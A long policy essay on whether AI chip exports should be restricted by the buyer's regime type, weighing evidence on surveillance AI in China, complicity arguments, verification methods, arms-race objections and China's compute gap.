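Amodei's fear of autocracy does not depend on one state dominating the world. Several AI powers could balance one another, and each could still use the technology to control its own people. The argument about repression starts there, and it applies to autocracies that will never lead in AI:

1. Rulers who don't face free elections stay in power partly by preventing and suppressing protest.
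2. They need many police officers and informers to do this, which limits how far they can go.
3. AI lets them do it better with fewer people.
4. Autocracies are likelier than democracies to use AI in this way.
5. Exporters should therefore not supply autocracies with AI.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 news-based records of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records for 2013 to 2019, which included 28,023 contracts between security bodies and face-recognition companies. They then tracked each prefecture, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

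Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police might have bought more in those places anyway, perhaps because the local economy was growing. To rule this out, the economists isolated the part of the unrest they could attribute to local weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. The effect estimated this way was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

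It is harder to measure whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore looked at weather that usually leads to more unrest, and found that it did so less where police had already acquired a lot of AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and surveillance cameras cut it by about half. The first estimate is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

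Two other results fit the argument. AI purchases by bodies outside the security services, such as public hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest, so the reduction probably didn't come from generally better local government. Police departments that had bought AI hired fewer people the next year, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is a small version of what Amodei predicts, with software doing some of the work of patrol officers.

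The companies benefited too. In the two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

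These results are a limited guide to export policy. The study counts reported unrest, so it can't distinguish people deterred by police from people who had become content. It covers face recognition from Chinese suppliers, not American chips or language models. It also covers only one autocracy, so it provides no evidence for the fourth premise, that democracies would use the same tools differently.

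### Which governments buy surveillance AI?

A second study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), compares countries using records of 1,488 international deals between 2008 and 2021, covering the 100 largest economies. The economists started with the bibliography of a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and added deals from company websites and news stories. They used Polity, an older index of regimes, to separate strong democracies from a combined group of weak democracies and autocracies.

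| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought about twice as much surveillance AI as the other group, partly because they are richer. The study's claim that the other group is more likely to import surveillance AI is relative to that group's imports of other frontier technologies. After adjusting for income and distance, the economists found that countries in that group were about 4 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given exporter, but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI.

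The pattern in Chinese exports is stronger. A weak democracy or autocracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a strong democracy to import surveillance AI from China, again relative to other technologies. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern. The economists suggest that Chinese products may suit these governments better, or that Beijing may subsidise the sales, but they can't determine the reason from their data.

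The timing of imports is the most suggestive part of the evidence. Weak democracies and autocracies were roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Strong democracies did not show this pattern, and imports from the United States did not rise with unrest.

Weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw larger declines in the quality of their elections. Purchases from the United States in those years were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less precise. The economists do not treat the technology as the cause. A government tightening its control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

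They also report that only 1 of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. With six transitions in total, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The data end in 2021, before the large language models that worry Amodei came into wide use. They record sales rather than uses, and American companies may not have disclosed embarrassing customers, though the results for China hardly change when the economists leave out American exports. The study also groups weak democracies with autocracies, so it can't show that excluding autocracies alone would exclude the dangerous buyers.

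Together, the two studies support a conduct test better than a status test. Face recognition reduced unrest when Chinese police bought it, but Chinese hospitals could buy AI without that effect. The timing of imports also suggests that officials should be wary of orders that arrive during unrest. The American crime control rule took a similar approach before 2020 through its exception for civil disorder.

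Police contracts also improved the face-recognition companies' commercial products, so an exporter who supplies only the civilian side of such a company may be helping its police business too. A conduct test limited to police buyers would miss those sales. This is a reason to restrict particular companies as well, as the United States did with its Xinjiang listings.

A stronger case for a status test would rest on the fact that general-purpose chips can be switched between uses. A ruler could take over a hospital's data centre, or leave ordinary work there and free other machines for the police. If inspectors can't detect this, officials might reasonably refuse all buyers in the country. But neither study measured how often such switching happens.

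Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, 3 had published limits on surveillance AI sales. IBM based its limits on regime type, Microsoft excluded police departments, and Google excluded all governments. In an earlier version of their study for the Brookings Institution, the economists instead recommended that governments regulate traded AI as a product with global externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside the deal. Regulators usually treat pollution this way, controlling the product or its use regardless of how the customer's country is governed.

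### When does a seller share the blame?

Philosophers writing about the ethics of trade with dictators have mostly discussed oil. Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, uses the example of Equatorial Guinea, where Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979. Obiang sells the country's oil abroad and spends the money on weapons, patronage and suppressing opponents. Wenar argues that the oil belongs to the country's people, so Obiang is selling stolen goods and foreign oil companies are receiving them.

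A ruler could sell the oil legitimately with the people's consent. Wenar argues that people can consent only if they can find out about the sales and stop them without suffering severe harm, and are free from extreme manipulation. Silence therefore doesn't count as consent in a country where protesters go to prison.

Wenar is writing about buying from tyrants, whereas an AI exporter sells to them. A chipmaker owns its chips, so the charge of theft doesn't carry over. His point about contribution does. Motorists help to pay for Obiang's security forces when they buy petrol made from his oil, and a company that sells a dictator a surveillance system contributes more directly. That suggests the following argument:

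1. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to serious abuse, even if someone else commits it.
2. A company that sells AI to an autocracy can foresee that the government will use it for serious abuse.
3. The company could refuse the sale at a cost that is small compared with the harm.
4. It should therefore refuse, and its own government should not license the sale.

The complicity argument doesn't depend on whether denial is effective. A French group took the TASS order that President Carter blocked, but one could still argue that Americans were right not to take part. However, a refusal that helps nobody is harder to defend if it harms others, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers.

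The second premise is often true. American companies that sold to China's police for years despite warnings could not credibly claim ignorance. But the premise fails for many other sales. In *What Our Dollars Fuel*, a review of Wenar's later book *Blood Oil* in The New Rambler, the reviewer compares Wenar's claim to blaming American property law for a factory owner's drinking because he buys the alcohol with his profits. Nearly all trade supports some distant harm. The reviewer suggests asking whether the harm is inexcusable enough, and its link to the transaction visible enough, to justify stopping the trade.

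Supplying face recognition to the allied monarchy's interior ministry would probably meet both conditions. Supplying chips to a children's hospital in the same city would not, unless there were signs that the ministry planned to use them. The distinction depends on the customer and the use, so complicity mainly supports a conduct test. The same reasoning applies to democracies, since a company that sells phone-hacking software to an elected government that spies on journalists shares responsibility for that spying.

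Wenar's discussion of commercial law suggests a more limited role for regime type. Someone buying a Rolex at a department store can assume that the shop has the right to sell it, but a prudent person would ask questions before buying one from a stranger with several watches inside his coat. Autocratic government could be a similar warning sign for an exporter. The company would have to investigate the customer more thoroughly, and refuse the sale if it got no good answers, even though autocracy alone wouldn't prove that the customer was going to misuse the chips.

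The argument comes closest to a status test when the government is the customer. Adapting Wenar's conditions for consent to purchases, an exporter could ask whether citizens can find out what their police have bought and object without severe consequences. In a closed autocracy they usually can't, so the exporter can't count on the public to prevent misuse. On this reasoning, the July 2026 exemption for all Emirati government agencies is harder to defend than a licence for a private bank in Dubai.

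Wenar's claim about oil, if accepted, could support a broader country test. He proposes a Clean Trade Act, under which importing states would judge which countries' people control their resources and refuse oil from the rest. If a ruler has no right to the oil money, an exporter who takes it as payment for chips may be receiving stolen money. The same would be true of payment for passenger aircraft or wheat, so the argument supports restricting trade with the regime in general rather than AI in particular.

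Crooked Timber's *Leif Wenar and the resource curse* (2008) raises the worry that people who want trade restrictions for other reasons would use Wenar's proposal to support their case. Supporters of chip controls could use the complicity argument in the same way. The US government cited surveillance when it restricted sales to China, then exempted the United Arab Emirates from licences without a human rights condition. Such selective use doesn't refute the complicity argument, but it suggests that abuse wasn't the deciding consideration, because a government that feared sharing the blame for abuse would also worry about the police in friendly countries.

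### Is regime type a good forecast?

A conduct test depends on evidence about a particular buyer, and a buyer can behave well until the chips arrive. This is the basis of the argument from prediction:

1. Exporters need to know how a buyer will use AI over its whole working life, not just how it behaves now.
2. Present behaviour is a weak guide, because governments can hide abuse, break promises or change their plans.
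3. Regime type is a better guide, because courts, elections and a free press also restrain future leaders.
4. Officials should therefore decide by regime type.

Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 partly because Beijing's power to demand data from them is a danger even if a given company has never received such an order.

The best-known evidence that regime type predicts behaviour is the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against one another. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that republics would tend to stay at peace with one another, and the political scientist Michael Doyle revived the idea in the 1980s. Researchers usually test it by comparing pairs of states year by year and counting conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Pairs of democracies fight such wars much less often than other pairs do.

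An exporter can conclude less from this than it might seem:

- **It concerns pairs of democracies.** Democracies have often fought autocracies, and sometimes started the war, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.
- **It concerns open war.** The United States helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president in 1954 by covert means, and democracies spy on one another.
- **It is weaker for new or unstable democracies.** India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in 1999, although Pakistan's army soon took power in a coup.
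- **Its cause is disputed.** During the Cold War most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union, so a shared enemy may explain part of the peace.

The finding gives a democratic exporter reason to worry less about war with a democratic buyer, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse an autocratic one, since most autocracies have never fought the United States. It also doesn't cover what a government does to its own citizens, or diversion, which can happen in a democracy such as Brazil.

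Regime type does seem to help predict how much a government abuses its own people. Established democracies generally torture and kill fewer of their citizens than autocracies do. In the trade study, strong democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest showed no clear decline in the quality of their elections, unlike the other group.

But the third premise requires regime type to predict misuse better than a buyer's record does, and neither the democratic peace research nor the surveillance studies test that. A proper test would compare governments with similar records but different regimes to see which later misused the technology. Records are probably quite informative, since governments that torture prisoners one year usually do so the next. The trade study also found that the same kind of regime behaved differently in quiet and troubled years, so an official who looked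 only at regime type would miss useful evidence.

Regimes also change. Myanmar's elected government, for example, could have bought AI technology in 2020 and lost power to the army a few months later. This risk matters more for model weights than for chips, because data centres replace chips every few years but a buyer can keep weights indefinitely.

The predictive argument therefore supports using regime type as evidence within a conduct or security test. Officials could reasonably set stricter conditions for a government buyer in a closed autocracy, for example by presuming denial unless the buyer accepted inspections that could show how it used the chips. The case for a strict status test is strongest for the weights of advanced models, because inspectors can't monitor every copy.

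## What is the case against a regime-type test?

Most opponents of a regime-type test would still refuse some buyers, either because the chips could reach a hostile army or because the particular customer is likely to misuse them. Some object to any large-scale refusal, arguing that American companies lose customers or that the rivalry with China becomes more dangerous.

### Security controls without the politics

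*Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF in the last days of the Biden administration, argues that officials should aim to keep China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from using computing power for hostile purposes. ITIF wanted officials to concentrate on the largest clusters, of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, because few companies or countries can build them and satellites can spot some of them.

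ITIF criticized the AI Diffusion Rule's national limits and did not discuss democracy, but similar reasoning counts against a regime-type test. If officials control chips only to keep them from hostile militaries, applicants know what evidence to bring and a rival knows what it would have to change. If officials must also consider the buyer's political system, they have to weigh the two aims against each other, as Swedish officials do in secret.

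Governments that use a regime-type test could also lose allies, which matters more for AI chips than for most goods because so few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a range of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so if one government drops out, it can leave a large gap in the controls. West German and British officials resisted political criteria during the CoCom years. In 2023 the Dutch government justified its controls on chipmaking equipment on security grounds, although the law also allowed human rights grounds.

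All five are democracies, so a status test wouldn't exclude any of them, and a shared cause might even help hold them together. A better reply is that security isn't a clear-cut criterion either. Officials have to guess what a government will do with its army, and the way its leaders make decisions is part of the evidence. Security controls can also extend to many countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government preparing for a war fought with AI has reason to guard its technology from third countries too, since they might smuggle chips onward or be easier to spy on. Brazil came under the licence requirement in November 2026 because of fears of diversion.

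An exporter who cares only about security also has no reason to stop the allied monarchy's interior ministry from using the 5,000 chips against dissidents.

### Judging buyers by what they do

Supporters of conduct tests object that a regime-type test punishes people for how they are ruled. They would judge each buyer by its conduct, so they could refuse a government ministry and still supply a hospital in the same country. Wenar's account of consent supports their objection: if citizens can't remove a ruler without risking prison, it is hard to hold them responsible for his rule.

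Belfield proposes a conduct test for whole countries, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI and check whether governments enforced them on their own companies. The chip-producing states would agree not to export large quantities of top-end chips to any country that failed, and would reconsider if it later complied. Because the test concerns supervision of AI developers, a democracy could fail it for lack of strict regulators, while an autocracy that had them could pass, so the test would do little to protect dissidents.

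Belfield acknowledged that excluded countries might see this as an unfair divide, as critics of the nuclear treaty see the one it creates. He also thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. If China couldn't join even by meeting the standards, the scheme would in practice be partly a test of alignment with the United States.

The main reply to any conduct test is that the exporter has to find out what the buyer does after delivery.

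### What can inspectors check?

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten methods that officials, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. They rate each method by their own judgement of how hard it would be to evade.

| Question | Method | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Visiting the data centre | High |
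| | Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High |
| | Timing the chips' replies to a signal | High |
| | Inspecting by video (two methods) | Medium |
| | Tracing shipping documents | Low |
| Who has them? | Checking customers' owners and links | Medium |
| | Auditing those checks | Medium |
| What are they for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low |
| | Auditing how much computing each cloud customer gets | Medium |

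Location is the easiest thing to check. In a random-return check, officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If someone had diverted a tenth of the monarchy's 5,000 chips, 30 requests would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, the chance would be about 26 percent.

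Timing can show roughly where a chip is because signals take longer to travel farther. A signal covers roughly 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a trusted server within two milliseconds is probably no more than 200 kilometres away. Engineers have built a basic version of this check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Smugglers could still interfere with the network or the servers, and the method can't track a chip that is switched off in a crate.

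Inspection visits can miss smuggling too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after shipping the real ones, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Use is much harder to check. An exporter can compare a customer's order with its line of business, and might question a small biology laboratory that wanted a huge amount of computing. But a front company can invent a suitable business, and the interior ministry wouldn't need to, because surveillance is part of its ordinary work.

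A computing auditor estimates the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. If the monarchy's chips were H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a month at 40 percent of capacity would come to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below the 10²⁶ threshold in the old control on model weights, so the auditor could rule out a training run at that threshold in that month. But the auditor could not tell from the total whether the chips had been used to analyse hospital scans or to search the population's messages.

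Belfield discusses cryptographic checks that would reveal whether a chip was busy without revealing what it was computing. These checks could help expose a secret training run while protecting customers' privacy, but they can't detect surveillance because they hide the content of the computation. To detect surveillance, inspectors would need to see the programs and at least some of the data, which could mean reading the messages they were trying to protect. An allied government is unlikely to let foreigners do this in its interior ministry.

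Some terms are enforceable now or will be soon. Officials can require a buyer to keep chips in a named building, or limit how much computing a cloud company sells to particular customers. The November 2026 rule on data centres makes limits on cloud sales more useful. Customers could spread their work across several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that those companies share information. They also doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027 would be enough.

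Confidence in a buyer's promise not to use chips for repression still depends mainly on the buyer's record and on what journalists, researchers and defectors reveal. Much of the evidence about Xinjiang came from leaked files, government purchasing notices and people who had left. Such evidence can justify stopping further shipments, but it may arrive years after the first one.

### The case for selling widely

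The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan takes almost the opposite approach to the entente. It proposes exporting American chips, models, software and standards together to countries willing to join an American-led AI alliance. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

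Supporters of wide sales expect each sale to lead to more. Customers who build on American chips write software for them and hire people who know them, which makes switching expensive. The revenue pays for the next generation of chips. If Washington blocks a sale, a competitor gets the order and probably later ones too. ITIF warned that countries forced to pick a side might choose China, since "only one of these countries is actively threatening to cut them off".

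This policy still involves choosing customers, because the plan also called for stricter enforcement against adversaries. In effect, the plan's offer depends on a country's alignment, so autocracies can qualify. Sacks went further and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. Security specialists in Washington disagreed, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes their anger when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

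The weakest step is the one from sales to influence. A Gulf ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, so selling the hardware doesn't ensure that anyone adopts American models or standards. Washington does keep some leverage, because chips go out of date quickly and customers want the next generation. But it can use that leverage only if it is prepared to refuse a sale, which is exactly what advocates of wide sales want it to avoid. (Nvidia, which called the controls "misguided", would also profit from wide sales.)

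ITIF's warning about lost customers also needs evidence on whether buyers can find substitutes, which varies by product and period.

### Does dividing the world by regime feed an arms race?

In his reply to Amodei, Tegmark calls the entente strategy a "suicide race". He argues that if democracies build powerful AI as fast as they can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both sides will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He expects one of them to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental work before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would lose control along with everyone else.

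This is mainly an objection to speed. Amodei's strategy combines building fast with withholding chips, but a government could withhold chips without building fast. A lead might even give democracies time to be careful, as Amodei hopes.

Tegmark's alternative is a conduct test that would also put pressure on other countries, and an autocracy, China, would be one of its two main enforcers. He would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, as long as it met national safety standards. Developers would have to hold back anything more general until they could give quantitative safety guarantees. Once the United States and China had adopted such standards for their own sakes, they would have a reason to impose them elsewhere by "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world".

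The main disagreement is probably over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. Tegmark says supporters of the entente accept that AI could escape control but predict that their own won't. Someone who shares that confidence has much less reason to give up a lead over China.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add the danger of war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the entente seeks such an advantage. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge who was ahead. They see reasons to doubt such a war would happen, since both countries have nuclear weapons and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the risk would grow if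 one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, questions whether the United States and China are in the kind of AI race that Washington describes. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he writes that the story of the two countries competing for world supremacy began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He argues that the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the real race is mostly among American companies.

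The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, sets out evidence about China. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would probably require. Rendall and colleagues also found, in October 2026, that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

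Public plans are imperfect evidence of what a secretive government intends, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI. The Chinese military could also use advanced chips without trying to build human-level AI. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's work weakens the claim that democracies must hurry to beat China more than it weakens the case for denying chips to China's military. He fears that the story of a race will come true because the Chinese government starts to believe it.

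People who want to sell more also use the same story. Both the Biden officials who restricted chips and the Trump officials who promoted exports said they were trying to beat China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

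A regime-type test would give China's leaders little reason to negotiate over the controls. China could in principle meet a security test by accepting inspections or limits on military AI, but to meet a regime-type test, the Communist Party would have to risk losing power in an election.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have talked about AI safety while the chip controls remain in place. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but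 China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

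Chip controls don't make talks between the United States and China impossible, at least when Washington justifies the controls on security grounds. But the agreements so far are too weak to show that the controls do no harm, since neither side has accepted a published limit that the other can check. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks describing AI as a race deepens mistrust when cooperation is most needed. Her view is hard to test, because disputes over trade and Taiwan could also explain the mistrust.

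### Objections to exclusion itself

China objects to exclusion whatever the criterion. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes drawing "ideological lines" or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. It says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, which directly rules out a regime-type test. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

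Critics reply that Beijing's concern for equality does not extend to all of its own citizens. Hine, in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, observes that China claims to act for the whole world's people but leaves out domestic critics, including the Uighurs, whom it subjects to AI surveillance and detention. China also restricts exports of its own AI technology. Still, it can offer open-source AI to countries that Washington turns away, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with it.

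Many developing countries have made a similar complaint about export controls for decades, and it doesn't depend on China's motives. They say a few rich states decide who may have useful technology, and do so in the name of security. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution against undue restrictions on technology for peaceful uses, with support from many developing countries and opposition from most Western ones. In 2024 it adopted by consensus a Chinese proposal to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities, which called for a non-discriminatory business environment.

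A regime-type test would affect these countries differently. Ghana and South Africa are democracies that faced a national limit on chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. Under a regime-type test, they could have bought them freely, while Vietnam would have lost access. The democracies might still object to having foreigners grade their elections every year, especially if one bad score could interrupt the supply of chips to their hospitals.

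The nuclear treaty addresses a similar complaint with a bargain in which states that give up nuclear weapons get a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's agency would likewise have a duty to share the benefits of AI. A strict status test offers people in an autocracy no such bargain, because they can't qualify until their government changes.

### Democracies misuse AI too

It is easy to accuse the United States of hypocrisy, since it exempted Emirati government agencies from chip licences and has itself dropped out of V-Dem's top category. American companies face the same charge. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from China, while asking for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. That same year, it chose the Emirates as the first foreign partner in its programme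 for democratic AI.

Hypocrisy in applying a rule causes practical problems. Other suppliers are less likely to give up sales for a principle that Washington waives for its friends, and a refused buyer has good reason to think that the principle is an excuse. But hypocrisy doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, since a government that sells to one dictator may still be right to refuse another.

A more basic objection is that elected governments also abuse AI. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and many families fell into debt. It used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for checks, and lack of Dutch citizenship counted as a risk factor. The Netherlands was a liberal democracy throughout, so a status test would have allowed exports of computers to the tax authority.

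Defenders of a status test can point out that journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, the government resigned in January 2021, and the state began paying compensation. Nobody in Xinjiang could have held the regional police to account in this way. But the correction took years, and for much of that time the courts sided with the tax authority. Democratic institutions made a remedy possible but did not prevent the harm, which is a reason to apply conduct tests to buyers in democracies too.

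## Does denying technology weaken repression or change regimes?

A government that blocks AI chip sales to an autocracy may hope to limit the country's total computing power, make repression harder, or bring about a freer political system. Achieving one of these aims doesn't imply achieving the others. For example, if a country loses nine-tenths of its chips and the police get first pick of the rest, the shortage hurts its AI companies without making dissidents any safer.

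### How far behind is China?

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in the country. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the data centre's chips have as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

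Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore roughly how much power the servers can draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the site probably contained. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

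Production figures show a similar gap, and unlike comparisons of single data centres, they don't depend on how many sites China spreads its chips over. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power.

Export controls explain a large part of this. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data, and its Chinese manufacturer can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 still relied on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

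There are other causes too. Chan said in written testimony to the House China committee that Chinese AI companies have far less capital than American ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. GuruFocus' *China’s AI Gambit* reports that Nvidia had licences to sell its H20 chip in China but had shipped none, because Beijing was advising companies to avoid it.

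Similar advice may help explain why so few H200s have arrived in China since Washington began to allow them in December 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts the number at about 40,000. The Council on Foreign Relations’ *China’s AI Chip Deficit* had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That could still happen if both governments allowed sales on that scale.

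### The chips that got through

Chinese companies also use many chips that Washington tried to keep from them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Chinese companies have generally been able to rent servers legally from foreign-owned data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diversion, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule on large Chinese customers should make such rentals harder.

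The evidence on smuggling is less complete but has become hard to dismiss. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of it, but in December 2026 he admitted to legislators that buyers had diverted chips to China (Dent 2026, *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, almost nine times what Horinger uses.

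Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth $3.2 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), which reprints the review, says the buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes buildings and planned purchases, so it doesn't show how many chips arrived.

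These leaks reduce the American lead but don't eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. IFP, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers one year's additions and assumes perfect enforcement.

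The controls have probably slowed China's AI industry considerably, though nobody can say exactly how much of the gap they caused. But a police force needs far less computing power than a company training a leading model.

### How much computing does surveillance need?

Suppose a city has 100,000 police cameras, and a face-recognition program checks five frames a second from each. If finding the faces in a frame and comparing them with a watch list takes 200 billion operations, the whole system needs 100,000 × 5 × 200 billion, or 10¹⁷, operations a second.

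An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations a second. If the police use 40 percent of that capacity, each chip does 8 × 10¹⁴, and the city needs about 125 chips. The inputs are assumed rather than measured on a real system, so the answer could easily be several times too high or too low. But even ten times as many chips would be only a quarter of the allied monarchy's order of 5,000.

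The table shows how many such cities various quantities of chips could serve.

| Quantity | Size in H100s | Cities served |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for remote customers, November 2026 | 760 | 6 |
| Yearly order outside the national limit, AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 14 |
| The monarchy's order | 5,000 | 40 |
| National limit for 2025–2027, AI Diffusion Rule | 50,000 | 400 |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 650 |
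| G42's allowance, November 2025 | 87,500 | 700 |

None of these limits would have stopped a city from running the system. A police force in an arms-embargoed state could rent all the computing it needed from a foreign data centre, and the centre would stay well below the November 2026 threshold as long as it had few other customers from such states.

The licence requirement for buying chips is stricter because it has no minimum quantity, so police in China need a licence for even one H100. But they could handle the city's workload with about 165 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold roughly 900,000 of those by March 2026. They could also use about 1,250 foreign chips with a tenth of the H100's speed, which would fall below the performance thresholds for advanced AI chips.

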